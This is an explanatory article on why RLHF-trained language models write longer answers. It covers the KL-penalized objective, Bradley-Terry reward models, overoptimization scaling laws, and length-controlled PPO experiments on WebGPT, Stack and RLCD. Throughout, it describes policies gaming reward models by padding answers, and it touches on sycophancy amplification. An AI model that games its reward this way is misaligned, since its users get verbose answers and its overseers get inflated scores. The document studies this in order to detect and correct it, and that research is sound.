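# Response length growth in RLHF: how models drift toward longer answers, and what happens when length is controlled

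## How preference training works and where length enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Models tend to write longer answers after this training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that training on one question-answering dataset raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is usually a word or a piece of one). The score that training was meant to raise also went up, but when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained.

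Longer answers are not always worse, and some of those extra tokens may have carried information that people wanted. The score cannot be used to tell whether they did, because almost all of its increase came from length.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces the SFT model. They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, and annotators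 mark the better one in each pair. Developers use this comparison data to train a reward model, which gives any response to any prompt a single number as its score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce responses with higher scores.

Annotators compare responses because comparing is easier than grading. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It takes the probability that annotators prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

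$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability is 73%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. The comparisons also do not show why one response won. Zhao gives an example of two answers to a medical question, in which the winner is cautious and the loser is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same rater would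 pick. The reward model has to infer this from other pairs, and it extrapolates where there are no similar pairs.

### The objective and its optimum

During reinforcement learning the model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. With nothing to hold it, the policy could move to any text with a high score, including text unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually the SFT model:

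$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. To compute it, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, and average over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the term subtracts per nat. Drift is the movement of the policy's typical responses away from the reference model's.

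This objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise $J$, which means that $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a very large beta the policy stays at the reference model. With a beta near zero it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

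At ordinary settings, a small difference in reward can tilt the policy strongly. Suppose the reward model scores a long response 0.1 higher than a short response to the same prompt, which corresponds to the earlier prediction that annotators prefer the long one 52.5% of the time. With beta at 0.05, the default that Ackermann and colleagues used, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long response by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, about 7.4. If the reference model chose between these two and wrote the long one 10% of the time, the optimal policy writes it 45% of the time. The effect is the same whatever caused the 0.1 difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same expression to distortions caused by the raters' condition when they judged. A distortion of size $d$ in the reward model multiplies the odds by $e^{d/\beta}$.

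Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can enumerate all possible responses. How close it gets depends on the model's capacity and the algorithm.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

Most of the early work on length uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy samples a response and receives a reward equal to the response's score minus the KL penalty. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to keep each update small.

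Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method: the policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Rewards of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So if four responses to a prompt are equally good and differ only in length, even a slight bonus for length in the reward produces full-sized advantages.

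Best-of-n involves no training. One samples n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from that model has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers like it because it applies a known amount of pressure to a reward model at little cost. (A further method, direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparison data without a separate reward model, and a later section covers it.)

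### How developers test reward models

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparison pairs, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score, with a tie counting as half. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally defines this measure. Random guessing yields 50%. The reward model behind the 230-token answers reached 61.5%, on a dataset where always choosing the longer response yields 55.7%.

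Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to find one good response among four, and then tested whether accuracy predicts usefulness. Benchmark score and downstream performance had a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling, but accuracy mostly failed to predict usefulness in PPO. When they trained policies against 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the ones in PPO, and some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy at all. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

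Part of the reason is that held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they test the reward model on the kinds of response it has already seen. Best-of-16 stays close to those kinds if the sampled model is similar to the one that wrote the pairs, but PPO keeps changing the policy, so its responses can move further away. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, notes that the optimized policy may put probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the comparison data, and that good prediction on the old distribution does not guarantee good prediction on the new one. Collecting more pairs of the old kind does not necessarily help. Ackermann and colleagues show that, even with unlimited pairs from the SFT model, a reward model with limited capacity learns the best fit for the SFT model's responses, which is generally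 not the best fit for the responses the policy writes later.

Their remedy was to retrain the reward model partway through, giving more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to write. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% under plain PPO to 73.6%, with no new labels. I would not credit all of that gain to a more accurate reward model.

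In a single-seed comparison, measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%.

### Overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when a policy moves too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. They then optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n, tracking both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

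They found that $d(a - b\,d)$ fits the gold score for best-of-n and $d(a - b \log d)$ fits it for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped. In their setup, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

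The paper uses length to illustrate how a proxy can fail. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, which stops being true beyond some length outside the data. If informative answers happen to be longer, selecting for length yields longer answers with no more information. A footnote reports observed cases of optimized policies writing very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

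The setup measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. If annotators overrate long answers, a gold model trained on their choices may overrate them too, so its score might not fall as answers get longer.

Later work found the same rise and fall under DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimization a given amount of comparison data can support, a question Gao and colleagues had left without a clear answer. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore supports only about 0.7 nats of additional divergence. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up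 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well, although a plain logarithm fits about equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

The downturn is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that is off by the same constant for every response still ranks them all correctly, so it does no harm under best-of-n. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors coincide with the changes that optimization favors.

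### Where length can enter

Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies. This bias, or some other push toward length, can enter preference training at five points.

1. Annotators may favor longer answers. Often they have good reason, since terse answers leave out qualifications, as Zhao notes, but a habit of choosing the fuller-looking answer produces the same labels.

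2. The comparison data may contain more pairs in which the longer response won. This was so in all three of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, by margins that look modest.

3. The reward model may rely on length more than the data warrant. Length is easy to learn from text, and accuracy or relevance is hard. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, count verbosity among the surface features that survive when training squeezes many human criteria into one number.

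4. The training algorithm can lengthen responses by itself. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, refers to a known bias in GRPO that can favor longer responses, and to a corrected objective that uses fewer tokens. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and responses grew longer without any rise in reward. Growth in length is therefore not enough to convict the reward model.

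5. The evaluator that compares the finished models, whether a person or another language model, may favor length as well. In that case the longer answers win, and the growth looks like an improvement.

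## Why length is cheap to change, and what a reward model's tests leave out

A slight preference for length in the comparison data can account for most of how training changes a policy. How far the policy moves along a feature depends on beta, on how much reward the feature earns, and on how much the reference model's responses already vary in it. Answers to the same question vary a lot in length but often much less in correctness, because a model that lacks a fact gets it wrong nearly every time. The formula for the optimal policy quantifies this difference.

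### The price of a feature

Let $f$ be a feature of a response that one can measure, such as its number of tokens. Suppose that the reference model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution in $f$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that each unit of $f$ adds $c$ to the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the distribution of $f$ becomes

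$$e^{-(f-m)^2/(2s^2)}\; e^{cf/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(f-m-cs^2/\beta)^2/(2s^2)}$$

The right-hand side is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same result for several features at once. It gives three quantities:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{cs^2}{\beta} \qquad \text{reward gained} = \frac{(cs)^2}{\beta} \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{(cs)^2}{2\beta^2}\ \text{nats}$$

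The reward gained is the shift times $c$. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, which for two normal distributions with equal standard deviations $s$ is the squared distance between their means divided by $2s^2$. The penalty is therefore $(cs)^2/(2\beta)$, half of the reward gained, so the objective rises by the other half. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a general formula for the highest value the objective can reach, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which gives the same answer in this case.

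The product $cs$ is the reward for shifting a feature by one standard deviation. The larger it is, the less KL divergence the policy needs for a given gain in reward. Using $D$ nats on a single feature raises the reward by $cs\sqrt{2D}$. To gain 0.3, the policy has to shift a feature with $cs = 0.3$ by one standard deviation, which takes 0.5 nats, or a feature with $cs = 0.1$ by three, which takes 4.5 nats. Returns diminish because the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, and the optimal policy stops where one more nat would add exactly beta to the reward.

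The relevant $s$ is the spread among responses to the same prompt. The reference model already gives long answers to questions that call for them, and the policy gains nothing from differences between prompts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a version that doesn't assume a normal distribution. They study the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, but their theorem holds for any bounded feature. The change in the feature's mean equals its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, divided by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large, this is approximately the covariance of the feature with the reward, divided by $\beta$. In the normal case, that covariance is $cs^2$.

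Training doesn't shift a feature that never varies across the reference model's responses. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of reference responses that have it. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the variance of correctness is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a question it answers correctly half the time. With the same reward for correctness and a large beta, training shifts accuracy on the first question about 25 times less than on the second.

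### A worked example

Suppose the reference model's answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, and the reward model adds 0.005 per token, so $cs = 0.3$. A second feature, quality, has $cs = 0.1$ and does not correlate with length.

| | Length, beta 0.2 | Quality, beta 0.2 | Length, beta 0.1 | Quality, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 1.5 (90 tokens) | 0.5 | 3 (180 tokens) | 1 |
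| Reward gained | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cost in nats | 1.125 | 0.125 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Reward rises three times as much per standard deviation of length as per standard deviation of quality. The gain depends on the square, so length contributes nine times as much as quality, or 90% of the total. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust beta during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Length accounts for 90% of that divergence too, whatever target they choose.

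A weak preference for longer responses among annotators is enough to produce this slope. Two random responses differ by 68 tokens on average, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.34. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer response would then win about 58% of the time. In WebGPT, the dataset behind the 230-token answers, the longer response won 55.7% of the time.

At beta 0.2 the policy's new mean length is 240 tokens, and about 6.7% of the reference model's responses are longer than that. If the comparison data were 20,000 random pairs of reference responses, close to the 19,600 comparisons in WebGPT, both responses would exceed 240 tokens in about 90 pairs. Only these pairs would test whether more length still helps at the lengths where the trained policy writes half of its answers. Another 2,500 pairs would match one such response with a shorter one.

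At beta 0.1, the new mean is 330 tokens. About 0.13% of reference responses are at least that long, and the expected number of pairs in which both responses are is 0.04, so there are probably none. To have 90 such pairs again, the developers would need about 49 million pairs in total. Experiments by Aouad and colleagues showed a similarly steep relationship between data and divergence.

Reweighting the existing pairs, as Ackermann and colleagues did, cannot replace the missing ones. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. The 20,000 reweighted pairs in the example are equivalent to about 220 ordinary pairs when beta is 0.2, and to less than one when beta is 0.1, according to the standard formula for effective sample size.

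### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that lengths follow a normal distribution, that the reward is linear in length, that length does not correlate with other features, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these holds exactly. (When features correlate, moving one drags others along.)

Real lengths cannot fall below zero, and they usually have a long right tail. Suppose that, past a certain point, the reference model ends its answer with the same small probability at every token. The chance of reaching a given length then falls exponentially. The optimal policy multiplies that chance by $e^{c/\beta}$ for each additional token, which is $e^{0.025}$ in the example. If the reference model would on average write more than about 40 further tokens, this factor grows faster than the chance falls, and the formula for the optimum no longer gives a finite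 length. The growth then stops only if tokens are capped or the reward stops rising with length. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that the KL penalty also fails to protect against a related problem, in which the reward model's errors have heavy tails (the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially).

Most experiments cap response length. On Stack, a dataset of technical questions from StackExchange, Singhal and colleagues note that the SFT model's answers were already close to the limit, so the policy could gain little reward by writing longer ones. A small increase in length under a cap is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

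The same researchers ran an experiment that can serve as a check on beta. They tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, which should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT the increase shrank from 130 tokens to 20, where the formula predicts 43. On Stack it shrank only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD, a dialogue dataset with machine-generated preferences, it grew from 35 to 38. The cap may explain the small change on Stack. On RLCD, training may have stopped before the KL penalty became the limiting factor, in which case the size of the penalty hardly matters.

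The example also describes a badly biased reward model, with a correlation of 0.95 between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. Under the formula's assumptions, the square of this correlation is the share of the reward gain that comes through length. Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation in five real reward models, using 64 responses per prompt from a small model on general instructions. It was 0.17 in an older reward model and ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 in four newer ones. Even at 0.17, only 3% of the gain would come through length.

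But a weak correlation can still change length a lot when beta is low. With the spreads of the worked example, a correlation of 0.13 raises length by about 12 tokens at beta 0.2 and by about 120 at beta 0.02. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy at beta 0.02 against the reward model with that correlation. After 600 steps with no length penalty and a cap of 256 tokens, its answers averaged 204 tokens, against 192 for the starting model. The comparison is loose, since the spreads in their run were surely different from the example's. Still, it illustrates that the formula describes the length training is heading toward, which a run may not reach.

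On WebGPT, the squared correlation instead underestimates length's share of the reward gain. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between reward and length, computed within batches rather than within prompts. Its square is 52%, but length accounted for 98% of the gain. This is probably because the theoretical optimum exploits everything that raises a score, including the quirks of single responses, most of which a network cannot learn as a general behavior. Writing more is a behavior that works on every prompt. Length is therefore also easy to change because it is easy to learn, which the KL divergence does not measure.

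The stated beta can also understate the optimization pressure, because some developers reset the reference model to the current policy partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training with these resets are equivalent, in the limit, to a single round with beta divided by $k$. Two rounds at beta 0.2 would then move length by 180 tokens, rather than the 90 from one round. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower beta gave equivalent reward model scores, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward.

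### Three meanings of "never validated"

A reward model's validated range consists of the kinds of response on which someone has checked its scores against people's judgments. When a policy exploits a score, people often say that nobody had validated the score on that kind of response. This can mean three things, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the policy's responses are longer than any the annotators compared. This happens in the worked example at beta 0.1, where the expected number of pairs beyond the new mean is 0.04. RLCD may be a real example, since its comparison responses averaged 45 tokens and the trained policy's averaged 94. Confirming this would require the full length distribution, because an average of 45 could still include many long responses. Labeling new pairs from the current policy addresses this problem directly.

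In other cases the data contain plenty of long responses but do not separate length from content. Suppose that every additional fact in the comparison data takes 30 tokens, and that annotators value a fact at 0.15. A reward model that adds 0.15 per fact and one that adds 0.005 per token then make the same prediction for every pair. Their held-out accuracy will be identical, and adding more pairs of this kind will not distinguish them. But a policy trained against the second model can gain 0.45 by adding 90 tokens of padding, which is the reward annotators meant to give for three facts. Pairs that state the same facts at different lengths would help distinguish the two models.

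WebGPT probably belongs here more than with RLCD. Singhal and colleagues report that answer lengths before and after training overlapped little, so the policy had moved far from the reference model. But the comparison answers averaged 169 tokens, against 100 for the SFT model, so annotators may still have seen answers as long as the policy's, which averaged 230.

Finally, developers may have tested the reward model's ranking but not the size of its score differences. Suppose annotators slightly prefer a 300-token answer to a 200-token one, which warrants a reward gap of 0.05, but the reward model gives a gap of 0.5. It passes the test because it ranks the pair correctly. At beta 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 12, instead of by 1.3 with the correct gap. A calibration test with a few hundred labels on such pairs would catch the error, because a gap of 0.5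 predicts that annotators choose the longer answer 62% of the time and a gap of 0.05 predicts 51%.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Doubling every score leaves rankings and accuracy unchanged, but has exactly the same effect on the KL-penalized optimum as halving beta. In the worked example, it increases the rise in length from 90 tokens to 180. GRPO cancels a uniform doubling, but not a distortion that stretches some score gaps more than others.

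Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and in the formula Shapira and colleagues derive for it, the reward enters only through each response's rank. Errors in the size of the scores therefore do no harm if the order stays the same. This may partly explain why, in tests by Malik and colleagues, benchmark accuracy predicted results under best-of-16 but mostly failed to under PPO. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different policies.

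Some evidence also suggests that the size of a reward model's scores carries information about length that is lost when the scores are used only to rank responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared training methods that used the same reward model, whose developers had trained its numerical scores to counteract length bias. Two methods that learned from the numerical scores showed less length bias than two that learned only which of two responses scored higher. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

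The policy drifts away from the reference model in all of these cases, but drift explains the failure only when it takes the policy beyond the lengths that annotators compared. If the data confound length with content, the reward model already overrates padded answers before training starts, and training makes them common. If the gaps are too large, the policy may be going too far in a direction that annotators do prefer. Calling every case drift wrongly suggests that staying close to the reference model is the cure. A larger KL penalty does keep the policy closer, but it also takes away the gain in quality, and in the worked example length's share stays at 90% at every beta.

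### When longer answers are better

Longer answers may simply be better. If readers gain 0.005 per token from fuller explanations, the additional 90 tokens are an improvement and worth the large penalty the policy incurs for them. Work on AI judges shows that length carries information in many settings.

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it among responses to the same prompt that are alike in every other listed feature. By this definition, length is often not spurious, because it stands in for unlisted features such as completeness. Adding completeness to the list could make length spurious, so whether length counts as a bias depends partly on which other features are measured.

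Several tests can separate the two explanations. One pads an answer with sentences that add nothing and scores both versions. If the padded version scores higher, the reward model is rewarding length itself. Another checks whether a measure not used in training, such as factual accuracy, rises as answers grow. A third holds length down during training and measures the effect on quality. If the additional tokens were useful, shortening the answers should make them worse.

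*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the last of these tests. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts. A variant whose reward accounts for length raised the model's score there from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra length wasn't needed for a large improvement. But under this variant, length rose during training before it fell, so longer answers may have helped the model find better ones that it could later shorten. The result also depends on the accuracy of the AI judge that scores the benchmark.

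This kind of evidence shows that a policy can write shorter responses and still be good, but it leaves open whether readers got anything from the longer policy's additional thousand tokens. Answering that requires comparing the content of the two policies' responses.

### Four questions for every case

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction for a bias has worked, even if the test includes the true reward. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the reference model. The correction then succeeds with one reference model and lowers the true reward with another, while every test score stays the same. To find out whether a correction worked, one can measure the true reward and the other unwanted features on responses from the policies trained with and without it. Two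 of the four questions below follow from this result, and the other two from the ways a score can lack validation.

1. Did lengths leave the range that annotators compared? The answer requires the distribution of lengths in the comparison data. The reference model's lengths are a poor substitute, as WebGPT shows, because the pairs may come from other models or from people.

2. Did the reward keep paying for length? What matters is how the reward changes with length among responses to the same prompt, at the lengths the policy now writes. If longer responses no longer earn more and the policy still grows, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in the training algorithm.

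3. Did an independent quality measure rise too? Factual accuracy and a blind comparison by people are candidates. Lamparth and colleagues warn against a judge that works from the same specification as the reward model, because its verdicts will follow the reward.

4. When length was held down, what else moved? A change in another unwanted feature is redirection, or reward bias substitution in their terms. They recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two reference models of different origin. None of the 30 published works on correcting reward biases that they surveyed reported enough to rule redirection out.

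## PPO on three question-answering and dialogue datasets

Outputs grew longer in one of the first large RLHF experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They expected length to complicate the results, so they used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and limited the models to 48 tokens. OpenAI's blog post about the study, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models came to write as much as the limit allowed.

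To estimate how much of the models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices. Its inputs were which two policies were being compared and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, the regression predicts how often annotators would choose each policy's summary if both were the same length. Annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and the regression predicted 65% at equal length. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one with only supervised training. Part of that third was probably a real improvement, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the models improved most on coverage.

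The reward model favored length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

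The limit on length did not prevent overoptimization, since the model could evidently raise its predicted score in other ways. When the KL penalty was weak, annotators liked the summaries less while the predicted scores kept rising. In a sample OpenAI published, the summary of a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics was a string of misspellings and swearing.

Two later projects supplied material for studying length directly. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser and released 19,578 human comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models as simulated judges and found that PPO lengthened the average answer from 278 to about 640 characters.

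### Three settings

Singhal and colleagues focused on length growth, which earlier papers had mostly treated as a side effect of PPO. They trained Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with PPO in three settings, using a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 150 to 200 training steps.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open-ended questions | Technical questions | Multi-turn dialogue |
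| Source of preferences | Human annotators | Upvotes on StackExchange | Prompts that ask a model for a better or a worse response |
| Comparison pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Mean tokens in comparison data | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Mean tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The researchers cut every test answer off at 256 tokens, which affects these averages. The Stack policy was at the limit, and some of its published sample answers break off mid-sentence. The researchers note that this policy tends to write without end after PPO.

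During training, answers were limited to 256 tokens on Stack but only 156 on WebGPT and RLCD. The WebGPT policy averaged 230 tokens in the tests, although it had never been rewarded for an answer longer than 156. It had probably learned not to stop before the limit, so it kept writing when the tests allowed longer answers.

### Comparing answers of equal length

To find out how much of the reward gain came from writing more, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length:

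1. Sort the answers from the SFT model and the trained policy into buckets 20 tokens wide.
2. In each bucket, subtract the average reward of the SFT model's answers from that of the policy's answers.
3. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it holds from both models.

The result is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that length does not explain. For example, suppose the SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, while the trained policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement (0.1 / 0.7) is independent of length.

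| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share, KL coefficient 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT depends on unusual answers, because the two models rarely wrote answers of the same length. The run with a higher KL coefficient is a better test because its answers averaged 120 tokens, so their lengths overlapped much more with those of the SFT model's answers. In that run, the non-length gain was 0.03 out of a total of 0.20. This is a larger share than 2%, but in both runs the reward hardly rose among answers of the same length.

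The Stack figures are harder to interpret. The buckets overlapped little there too, and the higher KL coefficient didn't help, since answers still averaged 250 tokens. The SFT model already wrote close to the length limit, so with a higher limit the non-length share might have been much smaller than 53%.

The method does not separate padding from useful content. If the policy adds a relevant fact and the score rises, the answer moves to a longer bucket and the method attributes the gain to length. The buckets also mix different kinds of questions. A 200-token answer from the SFT model probably belongs to a question that needed a long answer, while the trained policy wrote answers of that length for almost any question. Length's 98% share on WebGPT is also not comparable to the one-third that Stiennon and colleagues attributed to length, because theirs was a share of people's preference rather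 than of a reward model's score.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1, and an answer of $0.5L$ or $1.5L$ tokens scores 0.5. Another baseline was the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. Each cell below shows the average number of tokens and the win rate against the SFT model.

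| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. By this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a reward based only on token count.

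A preference for longer answers alone may explain the judges' choices on Stack, where picking the longest of eight answers was enough for a 57% win rate. It doesn't fit the results on the other two datasets, where the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those of the length-only policy but did worse. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons while writing just 18 tokens more than the SFT model.

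Training on length therefore also changed other features of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy lengthens its answers by being more descriptive. Consistent with this, removing the penalty produced longer answers with lower win rates on WebGPT and RLCD.

PPO may also have helped by making the output less random. The researchers sampled all answers at a temperature of 0.9, which keeps a lot of randomness, whereas Stiennon and colleagues got their best summaries at a temperature of zero. Nakano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning makes a policy's choices less varied. They also found that tuning the sampling temperature and training time of their imitation-trained model closed much of its initial gap with the reinforcement learning policy. If the same happened here, PPO with almost any harmless reward might beat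 the SFT model, which a run with a random reward would test.

### The reward models

The learned rewards could hardly beat a token count because they mostly measured length themselves.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
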